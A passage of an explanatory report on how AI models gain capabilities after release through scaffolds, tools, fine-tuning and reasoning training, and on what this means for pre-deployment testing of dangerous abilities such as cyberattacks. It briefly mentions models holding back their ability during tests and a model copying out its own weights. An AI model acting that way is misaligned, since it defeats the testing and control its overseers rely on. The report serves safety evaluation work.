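# Capability gains after release and the adequacy of pre-deployment testing of AI models

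## What a pre-release test measures and what can change afterwards

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. These tests, and the judgement the company or a public authority draws from them, make up the pre-deployment assessment. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts.

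A pre-release assessment tests a model at one point in time, but people go on using the model long afterwards. They write better software around it, train it further, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power on each task. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call these changes post-training enhancements, because they raise performance without anyone training a new model. How long an assessment stays useful depends on how large the gains are and who can make them. Answering either question requires being precise about what the testers tested.

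### One agent, one task

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly each unit in a neural network affects the next. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of development, sets these numbers by running the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. Inference means running the finished model, and inference compute is the computing power this takes.

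The bare model takes in text, puts out text and stops. It has no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face's glossary for engineers, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that feeds it prompts, carries out the actions specified in its output and determines what happens next. A model working inside a scaffold is an agent. Suppose an agent has to fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password empty, an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A run might go as follows.

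1. The scaffold sends a prompt with standing instructions, a description of the fault and a list of tools: read a file, edit a file, run the tests.
2. The model returns a few lines of structured text that ask for the file where the program checks passwords. This is a tool call. The model itself has opened nothing; the scaffold recognises the request, opens the file and adds its contents to the text.
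3. The scaffold sends the longer text back. The model asks for an edit that rejects empty passwords, and the scaffold makes it.
4. The model asks for a test run. One test fails, because the page still accepts a login with no password field at all, and the scaffold adds the error message to the text.
5. The model asks for a second edit and a second test run. Everything passes, the model returns an ordinary message with no tool call in it, and the scaffold ends the run.

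The scaffold called the model six times, each time with the same weights. Anything the model seemed to learn along the way, such as why the test failed, was in the text that the scaffold kept sending back. A scaffold that left out error messages might well have ended with a broken login page. One that started twenty separate runs and kept the best would have used about twenty times the inference compute and had a better chance of success. In fine-tuning, by contrast, a developer might collect the records of many successful repairs, train the model on them and save a new set of weights.

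According to Anthropic, evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together, so a score describes the combination. *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that every fine-tuned model lost performance in at least one scaffold other than the one used in its training. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) conclude more generally in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's capability, made without specifying the set-up that produced it, is only a claim about a test configuration.

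### From a threat to a release decision

An assessment runs from a threat to a capability threshold, then through test tasks, elicitation and a score to a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one company's version. The threats it covers are those of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. For each kind of threat OpenAI sets thresholds, levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. (The second threshold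 has an alternative route, through new attack strategies that the model devises and executes itself.)

Testers can't try out a model's dangerous abilities on a real power grid, so they write tasks that stand in for the threat. They run each task several times because a model's output varies, and a program, another model or a person grades the results. The meaning of a score depends on how the trials are counted. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials will pass three in a row about 42% of the time, but will pass at least one of three about 98% of the time. The first figure matters to a customer who needs reliability, and the second matters to an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again. Anthropic's engineers also warn that when a strong model scores zero over many trials, the usual cause is a broken task. Because a zero is the reassuring result in a test for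 dangerous abilities, testers have particular reason to check that the task can be solved.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI treated all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity. Two of them could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but OpenAI's testers did not get them to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets autonomously. OpenAI therefore placed them below Critical and released them with safeguards. For its next model, Astra, OpenAI first reported that preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) then concluded that Astra meets the threshold "with the right tools and access". Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework that sets these thresholds, so later versions may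 word them differently.

The condition about tools and access matters a lot because the threshold concerns what a model can do inside some suitable scaffold, while testers can only try the scaffolds they have. Testers try to close this gap through elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: better prompts, tools such as a command line or internet access, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another.

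METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a procedure for deciding when testers have done enough to improve an agent's performance. Testers improve the agent on one set of tasks until they have dealt with the main causes of failure, then run it on a second set that they held back. They sort the remaining failures into three classes. Some are spurious, such as when the scaffold cut off the instructions or the model refused on ethical grounds and a little fine-tuning would remove the refusal. Testers should fix these or count the run as a success. Others are "real", such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical point, and these stand if an honest effort on the practice tasks did not fix them. The rest are trade-offs, where a fix for one task causes problems in another, and METR allows testers to treat these as either spurious or real. METR described the procedure as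 informed guesswork, since it had not yet used it to run a full evaluation.

METR's category of "real" failures includes those that a better scaffold or tool would fix, if building it would take a lot of labour, and someone may do that work after release.

Outside testers often have little time even for the remedies that need fewer resources. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many outside testers can only send prompts and read the replies. OpenAI says in its framework, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that it regards the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

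### Shortfall and growth

How far above that bound the truth lies is a quantity one can define. Let t0 be the date of the assessment and C the tested capability, meaning the best score the assessment found. Let R(t) be the reachable capability at date t: the best score on the same tasks that anyone with a given kind of access could get from the model, using the enhancements available by then and spending no more than a budget b. The elicitation gap at date t is R(t) minus C, and it has two parts:

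R(t) − C = [R(t0) − C] + [R(t) − R(t0)]

The first bracket is the test-date shortfall, the performance that was achievable on the day of the test but that the testers missed. They may have run out of time or used a poor scaffold, or the model may have held back its ability, as some models can. The second bracket is later growth, which comes from scaffolds, tools, training methods and price cuts that did not exist at t0. Even the most careful test on that date could not have measured it.

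The definition must include the budget because R would otherwise have no upper limit. With enough money, someone could continue pre-training until the model matched any other. The definition should also make clear whether b covers one-off work such as fine-tuning, the running cost of each task, or both.

In an invented example, a developer tests a model in January on 100 hacking tasks and sets its threshold at 60 solved. Its testers get the model to solve 40. A better team, working that same month with published tools and a budget of €20,000, would have reached 48. By the following January, a new scaffold and cheaper inference raise the best score achievable on the same budget to 63.

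| Invented figures | Budget €20,000 | Budget €200 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested capability, C | 40 | 40 |
| Reachable in January, R(t0) | 48 | 38 |
| Reachable a year later, R(t) | 63 | 50 |
| Test-date shortfall | 8 | −2 |
| Later growth | 15 | 12 |
| Elicitation gap | 23 | 10 |

A perfect test in January would have produced a score of 48, and the developer would still have released the model as safely below 60. Better elicitation could have removed 8 points of the gap. Dealing with the other 15 required a second test or a safety margin, which is a distance kept below the threshold to allow for missed capabilities and possible later gains. The right-hand column shows how much the result depends on the budget. For someone with €200 to spend, the model is still below the threshold after a year, and the shortfall is negative because the testers spent more than that person can.

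In practice nobody observes R. Every score, including the best one a year later, is a lower bound on it. METR recommends two follow-up checks that correspond fairly well to the two brackets. First, another team tries to improve substantially on the first team's result. If it uses only tools available at the test date, its improvement estimates the shortfall. Second, evaluators measure how agents perform later and compare this with the original projection. Without the first check, the second gives only the shortfall and growth combined, so a critic can mistake growth for the result of a careless test, or the result of a careless test for growth.

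Because tasks differ in difficulty, a rise from 40 to 48 may be a smaller achievement than one from 55 to 63. This is one reason researchers also express gains as the extra training compute that would have produced them. R can also fall, because a developer that serves a model from its own machines can withdraw a tool or tighten a limit, which reduces what outsiders can get the model to do.

The elicitation gap usually makes tests understate what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar term, "evaluation gap", for the tendency of models to do better in pre-deployment tests than in real work, so that the tests overstate their practical usefulness. One test can have both problems, because a model's typical performance in messy conditions differs from the best performance a determined person can get from it. For a threat assessment, the best performance generally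 matters more.

### Who can enhance a model, and with what access

Testers also need to specify the determined person's abilities. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users vary in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI as requiring elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. Six kinds of actor cover most cases.

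| Who | Access | What they can change | Weights afterwards | Can the developer cut them off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The finished product | Prompts, files, the tools the product offers | As tested | Yes |
| Scaffold builder | The model through a programming interface | Instructions, tools, memory, number of attempts, other models in the system | As tested | Yes |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Sends training examples, never holds the weights | All of the above, plus the training of a private copy | Altered copy on the developer's servers | Yes |
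| Holder of open weights | The complete weights | Everything, including built-in safeguards | As many altered copies as the holder likes | No |
| Thief of weights | The complete weights, without permission | The same, given computers to run them on | The same | No |
| Developer | Weights, training data, methods and staff | Everything, for all users at once | Altered whenever it issues an update | Does not apply |

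The first three actors use a hosted model, which people can reach only through its developer's servers. Each has little access to the model, but there may be a great many of them. METR argues that even when nobody outside the developer can fine-tune a model, it is hard to set an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling will achieve, and that users of a widely deployed model will try many different approaches. A small team of testers can't try as many.

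Charnock and colleagues sort the access that testers receive into black-box (prompts and replies), grey-box (some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word) and white-box (everything, including the ability to fine-tune). The same scale can describe the people whom the tests are supposed to anticipate, although a customer who can fine-tune the model but has no other white-box access doesn't fit neatly into any category. A black-box tester has less access than that customer and far less than someone who steals the model, so the test score may be a poor guide to what either could get the model to do.

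Fine-tuning also takes little compute, typically less than 1% of what the original training used, Davidson and colleagues estimate. They conclude that a much wider range of people can enhance a leading model than can train one. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any of these people can enhance it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers cannot recall an open-weight model and that its safeguards are easier to remove than those of a closed model.

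Someone who steals a model's weights has nearly the same powers, though fewer people would have them. The European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no prior access to the company. It counts insiders separately and includes among them a model that copies out its own weights. A group that has spent a million euros on a theft can probably also pay for good elicitation, so the €200 column above is the wrong one to use for this case.

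Developers can also improve a model's capabilities after release, though they are easy to overlook because they ran the test. They have the best scaffolds and the most computing power, and when they add a tool to a popular product, every ordinary user can do more with the model that same day.

### Three hard cases

**A model given a web browser.** Davidson and colleagues discuss WebGPT, an early system whose makers changed a model's weights by fine-tuning it to use a browser, with about 0.01% of its original training compute. A present-day model that already knows how to make tool calls needs no such training. A scaffold builder describes the browser in the prompt, and the weights stay the same. "The model now has web access" can therefore mean either change, and both count as enhancements under the definition of R. What an agent can reach through a browser also changes as the web changes.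 If someone publishes a working attack method in June, an agent with a browser can reach more in July than in May, even though nobody has changed the model or the scaffold.

A system can combine several companies' models, because an agent can hand part of a job to a sub-agent with its own model and scaffold, as Hugging Face explains. For example, company A's model might plan an attack, company B's might write the code, and an open-weight model might do whatever the other two refuse to do. If together they solve 70 tasks, a literal reading of the definition gives A's model a reachable capability of 70. But even the weakest old model would reach 70 if its scaffold forwarded every question to the others. The definition therefore needs to be supplemented with a comparison between the system and the best one that the same budget could buy without A's model. If that one solves 65 tasks, A's model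 contributes 5.

OpenAI makes a comparison of this type in biology, where the High threshold is based on how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. That baseline excludes every recent rival, so it cannot separate A's contribution from B's. Subtraction can also mislead. If A's and B's models can replace each other, removing either one does not lower the system's score, so each looks harmless even though the pair does not. A tester should probably report both the system's score and how much it changes when a model is removed. A developer cannot measure either by testing only its own model.

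**A model whose weights change during use.** Much of what looks like learning in current products is memory that the scaffold stores as notes outside the model and adds to the prompt when they seem relevant. Deleting the notes restores the model as tested. Continual fine-tuning instead changes the weights themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the ways developers keep released models up to date. After the first update, the model in use no longer has the weights that were tested, and if each customer's copy learns separately, there are soon thousands of different sets of weights.

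The definition still works if t0 refers to one saved copy of the weights and every update is treated as a fine-tuning of that copy, with the resources it uses charged to the budget. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* similarly treats a model as having many versions, which may differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A risk assessment generally has to cover the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. But treating updates as versions of the same model does not provide test results for versions that appeared after testing ended.

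The weights are thus worth tracking separately from capability. Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into five types. Prompting, scaffolds and methods of choosing among several answers generally leave the tested weights unchanged, even when they require a second model to judge the answers. Adding tools may or may not change the weights, as the browser example shows. The fifth type, better data for fine-tuning, always changes them. If the weights are the same, a tester can load the original file, repeat the old test with a new scaffold and attribute the difference to the scaffold. If they have changed, the tester also needs a saved copy of the original weights, which only the developer can provide for a hosted model.

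## Enhancement gains measured in training compute

Equal rises in score can reflect unequal improvements, so Davidson and colleagues measure gains in a common unit, training compute. Models trained with more compute generally do better on most tests. If a new way of prompting improves a model as much as training it with five times the compute would, the prompting method's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

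### Definition and lower bounds

The calculation has four steps. (C stands here for compute, not for tested capability as in the previous section.)

1. Train a model with compute C, split between model size and training data in the most efficient way, and measure its performance p.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute with which a model without the enhancement would reach p*.
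4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Step 3 usually requires a model that nobody has trained. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on other researchers' results, which they searched for pairs of models: a small one with the enhancement and a larger one without it. If the small model scores higher, C′ must exceed the larger model's training compute, and the gain must exceed the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the small model's. Nobody knows by how much, so most of the published figures are lower bounds. When the small model only came close to the larger one, Davidson and colleagues used the ratio as a rough estimate. When they had scores for several sizes of plain model, they could fit a curve and read C′ off it.

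A lower bound of this kind holds only for the benchmark (the standard set of test tasks) used to compare the two models. The gain on other tasks could be smaller.

The table gives examples of all five types of enhancement. Costs cover computing only, and running cost is given as a multiple of the same model's cost per task without the enhancement.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Running cost |
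|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine, calendar and others | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: examples that lead the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Scaffold | LATS: an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short programming tasks | None | 80× |
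| Choice among answers | A second model rates 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | 0.05% | 200× |
| Data | Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests; over 67 on hard mathematics | 10% | 1× |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some above 20. In a shorter summary, Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain between 5 and 30. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

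These figures describe techniques from 2020 to 2023, applied to models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and some of the techniques were already standard when the survey appeared. Any technique a developer builds into a model before the pre-deployment assessment already contributes to the tested capability, so it can't produce an unexpected gain after release. The survey is better evidence of large past gains from techniques that need little compute than of how much any current model can still improve.

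### Three derivations

The result for rating answers comes from work by Karl Cobbe and colleagues in 2021. They had a model write 100 answers to each of 7,500 mathematical word problems, then fine-tuned a copy of the model, called a verifier, to predict which answers were correct. For each new problem, the original model writes 100 answers and the system submits the one the verifier rates highest. A model with 6.7 billion weights did better with this method than a model with 175 billion weights that was fine-tuned but had no verifier. Both belong to the GPT-3 family, whose models were all trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so their training compute is proportional to their size. The larger model is about 26 times the size of the smaller one, so the gain from the verifier is equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

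Training the verifier took about 200 tokens for each of 750,000 answers, or 150 million tokens in total, which is 0.05% of the 300 billion. But with the verifier, the small model needs about 200 times its normal compute to answer each question. The large model is 26 times the size, so it needs only about 26 times as much compute as the small model alone. The small model with a verifier therefore uses nearly eight times as much compute per question as the large one. This suits someone who can't afford to train the large model and needs only a few answers, but not a company with millions of customers.

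Hunter Lightman and colleagues later improved the verifier. A verifier that learns only from final answers also learns to approve faulty reasoning that happened to end well. They had people check each step of the reasoning and trained the verifier on those judgements, which raised the score on a mathematics test by about 8 percentage points. To convert points into compute, Davidson and colleagues assumed that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. If k times the compute adds s points and the enhancement adds d points, then

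gain = k^(d/s)

A model trained with about 200 times the compute scored 72%, compared with 52% for the smaller one. So k is 200, s is 20 and d is 8, and the gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8. The fine-tuning took only 0.001% of the training compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take over a thousand hours even at five seconds each.

The same formula gives a far larger and far less reliable result for LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions and uses feedback to choose which branches to pursue. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, an agent scored 71 with LATS and 32 with a simpler scaffold called ReAct, so d is 39 points. For s, Davidson and colleagues used the 15 points by which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 with ordinary prompts. For k, they used 10, since common estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times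 that of GPT-3.5. (OpenAI has not published either figure.) The gain is 10^(39/15), or about 400.

The process-feedback estimate stays within the 20-point range that the two models covered, because the gain was only 8 points. The LATS estimate extends a line through only two data points to more than twice its length. It would have been about 90 if GPT-4's lead had been 20 points, and about 7,900 if the lead had been 10. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain. For their main results they relied on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, where GPT-3.5 inside LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. That comparison supports a gain above 10 without fitting a line.

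### Why a large figure can mislead

The formula has s in the denominator, so the gain becomes enormous where extra training compute hardly helps. Suppose an enhancement adds the same 10 points on each of two tests. On one, ten times the compute adds 20 points, so the gain is about 3. On the other, ten times the compute adds only 2 points, so the gain is 100,000. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Minerva. Using a curve fitted to its scores, they estimated a combined gain of 1.2 million from fine-tuning and choosing the most common of many answers on one mathematics benchmark, and they remarked that some of these estimates seemed implausibly high.

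Researchers also tend to publish results on tasks that suit their technique, and are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it is flattering. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, shows how much the choice of test matters. Its gain was over 3,900 when people judged how well it followed instructions, but it gained nothing on many standard language benchmarks.

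A weak baseline has a similar effect. The figure of 9 for chain-of-thought prompting comes from PaLM, whose largest version had too little training data for its size. A better-trained model of that size would have been harder to match. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a newer family of models and got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. The eighth, a set of algebra problems, gave a gain of 0.05, which would imply that reasoning step by step severely hurt performance. In fact, chain-of-thought prompting raised the larger model's score on that dataset by more than ten points. The calculated gain was so low because, without chain-of-thought prompting, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the fitted curve sloped the wrong way.

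For agents, there may be no baseline. A bare language model can't run a program or operate laboratory equipment, whatever its training compute, so C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many scaffolds and suggested comparing one agent design with another. This is a serious limitation for pre-deployment assessments because many of the most important tests, including those for cyberattacks, involve agents.

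The running budget can even determine whether there is a gain. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares openly available models before and after the large-scale further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. The further-trained versions did better with one attempt per task, but with enough attempts, the original models in a lightweight scaffold solved a wider range of tasks at least once.

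The survey still has value, because the errors don't all inflate the results, and even a gain of 2 is large for a change as small as adding a few sentences to a prompt. But the individual figures are too uncertain for a developer to use in setting a safety threshold.

### Reasoning models

The most careful later estimate concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It fits an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models, finds the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divides that figure by GPT-4o's training compute.

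On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 9. On other tests and pairs of models, the multiplier ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

Part of the gain came from running the models for longer. Epoch AI used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, to separate this effect from that of training. It found that the two contributed about equally. With extended thinking, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as much text. The two gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold total gain means roughly threefold from each.

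The estimate applies to a wider range of tasks than most of those in the 2023 survey, because only about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. But Epoch AI had to guess which older model each reasoning model was built from, because the companies have not confirmed the pairs. Another weakness is that most benchmarks have answers a program can check, and reasoning training works best on such tasks. Progress in pre-training methods also complicates the fitted curve and, according to Epoch AI, may have made the gain look smaller than it was.

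Anyone who assessed GPT-4o in May 2024 did so before OpenAI had introduced a reasoning model. If the estimate is about right, within months a single new training method was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training. OpenAI could have used the method on GPT-4o, but few outsiders could, since they didn't have the weights.

### From single gains to an annual rate

A developer deciding how far below a threshold to stay would want to know how fast such gains accumulate. Davidson and colleagues recommend such a safety buffer, which a later section examines, but they don't estimate the rate. Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024) tried to estimate it in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, a quantitative risk assessment group. They focused mainly on models whose weights are public, stolen or leaked, and so beyond the developer's control.

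Lifland and colleagues first reduced each published gain to reflect an "average task" rather than the benchmark chosen by the enhancement's inventors. For example, WebGPT's browser had a gain of perhaps 20 on questions of fact. They reasoned that it would help with about two fifths of the tasks they cared about, so they reduced the gain to 8.

Next they combined the enhancements within each of the five types. To avoid counting similar tools twice, they raised the weaker one's gain to a power between 0 and 1, using a lower power for a larger overlap. A second tool, which retrieves relevant text, has a gain of 2 and overlaps heavily with the browser, so adding it raises the total from the browser's 8 to 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9. Toolformer, with a gain of 7 and a power of 0.3, raises the total to 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16. By October 2023 the totals were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among answers,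 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools.

Finally they sorted the five totals from largest to smallest and combined them with a constant M between 0 and 1:

total gain = C0 × C1^M × C2^(M²) × C3^(M³) × C4^(M⁴)

The largest category counts in full, and each later one counts for less. For M they chose 0.6, which gives

169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 169 × 21 × 3.9 × 2.3 × 1.4 ≈ 45,000

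Multiplying the five totals together would have given about 860 million. The middle column of the next table repeats the calculation for the other values of M that Lifland and colleagues considered defensible. The arithmetic in the table is this report's, based on their growth rates. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| M | Total gain by October 2023 | Growth, orders of magnitude a year | The same as a yearly factor |
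|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1,200 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 0.45 | about 5,700 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.6 | about 45,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | about 2.4 million | 1.6 | 40 |

The preferred rate follows from the totals. In May 2020 the only enhancement on the list was giving the model a few solved examples in the prompt, with a gain of 26. The total grew from 26 to 45,000 in about three and a half years, which is close to one order of magnitude a year.

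There is almost no evidence for the value of M, yet changing it moves the table's total by a factor of 2,000. Most of that evidence is one case on HotpotQA, where LATS and ReAct had estimated gains of 400 and 4 separately and about 1,850 together, slightly more than the product of the separate gains. But all three estimates depend on the same 15-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The running total for data also jumps without explanation from 30 to 134 at a technique that should have added nothing, given the power assigned to it. Without that jump, the data total would be about 38, and the overall gain at M = 0.6 would fall from 45,000 to about 19,000.

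A bigger difficulty is how much the enhancements cost to run. Lifland and colleagues define an enhancement as something that multiplies the running cost by no more than about 100, yet their own list puts rating 100 answers at 200 times the normal cost and LATS at about 160. Combining the two might cost 32,000 times the normal amount per task if the costs multiply. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that researchers were using more and more compute on enhancements over the period, so part of the trend reflects larger budgets rather than better techniques. In the other direction, they probably missed many enhancements whose gains nobody had measured. They guessed that these biases would roughly cancel out.

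The trend can't continue indefinitely for a single model either. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any enhancement could make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, and they estimate that the maximum gain in that case is equivalent to less than four orders of magnitude of training compute. The yearly rate also mixes results from different base models, so it doesn't show how fast any one model improved.

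Estimates of general progress in training methods offer a rough comparison. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three, which find that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, a factor of about 3 or 4 a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, gives a much higher figure of about 60 a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). A factor of 10 lies between these figures, but that does little to confirm it, because the other estimates compare newly trained models with older ones, whereas Lifland and colleagues wanted to know how much an existing model improves without retraining.

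Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the rate too seriously. They argue that the unit becomes vague over long periods, because nobody would train a model with 10,000 times the compute and change nothing else about the method. They recommend experiments that hold the base model fixed and try many combinations of enhancements, and they tentatively advise forecasting raw performance on relevant benchmarks instead of compute-equivalent gains.

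### Forecasting scores instead

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted the raw performance of the best agents on three benchmarks in January 2026, and those predictions can now be checked. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real faults in open-source software for agents to repair. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions. RE-Bench tests research engineering in machine learning, and a score of 1 is human expert level.

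The forecast has two steps. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one, gives each model a rating like a chess player's. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best ratings over time, then an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score:

rating = a × date + b

score = σ(m × rating + n), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The constants a, b, m and n come from past data. Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on 38 existing models by predicting later scores from earlier ones. Its typical error was about 9.5 percentage points for the leading models, and some of the forecasts covered only about two months.

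They made two versions of the forecast. For low elicitation, they ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and allowed up to 50 messages per run. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards, where teams use scaffolds adapted to the benchmark and often spend more compute per task. RE-Bench had no such public results, so they made only one forecast for it.

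| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 76.8% (February 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 80.9% (November 2025) |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | No matching result |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 89% (model of November 2025) |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | No comparable measure |

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was slightly too optimistic. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and There's AI For That's list of dated results, *SWE-bench Verified*, shows nothing higher until April 2026. Pimpale and colleagues also expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026. That date was nearly right, since Inside Job's April leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%.

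The low forecast was much too low. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports a run that put every model in the same small scaffold, which SWE-bench describes as a simple loop with a command line, not tuned for higher scores. Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, about 23 points above the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had expected simple scaffolds to reach 90% in January 2028. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in the same type of scaffold, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

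Extra thinking during the test probably explains only part of the error. Most of the leading models in February ran with a high reasoning setting, which the forecast had not accounted for. But Claude Opus 4.6, listed without that setting, scored 75.6%, and in Anthropic's tests, turning off extended thinking did not change Opus 4.5's score. A change in how developers train models is a more likely cause. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models from before the reasoning era and warned that a new training method could make progress faster than they predicted. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress, with the best models' yearly improvement on Epoch's general index rising from about 8 points before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards.

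The results on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability, were even more surprising. *Cybench*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results, reports single-attempt success rates of 89% for Opus 4.5 and 100% for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on 35 of the benchmark's 40 exercises. Even under high elicitation, Pimpale and colleagues had not expected 90% until December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April. Because their two Cybench forecasts were close together, they suspected that nobody had yet tried hard to elicit performance on it. Single-attempt rates may still understate the threat, and Anthropic's security researchers recommend repeated runs because they better represent a motivated attacker.

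Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists benchmark success rates of 62% for Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6. These rates count each task as passed or failed, while the forecast of 0.73 was for an average score relative to experts, so they don't show whether the forecast was right.

Raw scores have their own problems. A benchmark can't measure further gains once models solve nearly all of it, and a model may have seen the answers in training. Anthropic found reworded questions from a mathematics competition in the training data of Opus 4.5 despite several filters meant to remove them. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* warns that scores near the top of that benchmark are less informative about the best models for both reasons, and links to OpenAI's explanation of why it stopped using the benchmark. Still, these forecasts were specific enough to check, and they turned out to be wrong. Nobody can check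 in the same way whether enhancements added one order of magnitude of compute a year.

The forecasts also don't isolate the gains that matter for a pre-deployment assessment, because they predict what the newest models will do with the newest scaffolds, and most of the rise between 2024 and 2026 came from new models. Someone who released a model in 2024 needs to know how much that same model could do in 2026. To find out, testers have to keep the weights fixed and vary the rest of the system, as METR and others have done. In one such comparison, by Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, which used more compute per task and prompts written for the benchmark.

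## What different scaffolds add to the same model

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain had several causes besides the scaffold. Cleaner experiments use the same weights and tasks and change as little as possible apart from the scaffold. Their results range from no measurable difference to about 80 percentage points.

### Small gains over a competent scaffold

In March 2024 METR tried to get a rough idea of how much a modest amount of extra work could add to an agent, because its draft evaluation procedure called for a safety margin to cover such gains. It assembled 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple online game and answering hard science questions with the help of a browser. Question answering and reasoning puzzles carried about 60% of the weight and hacking exercises 2%. METR then ran GPT-4 in four scaffolds that roughly retraced its own progress over the previous year:

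- *Basic* had a short prompt and let the model run commands and Python programs.
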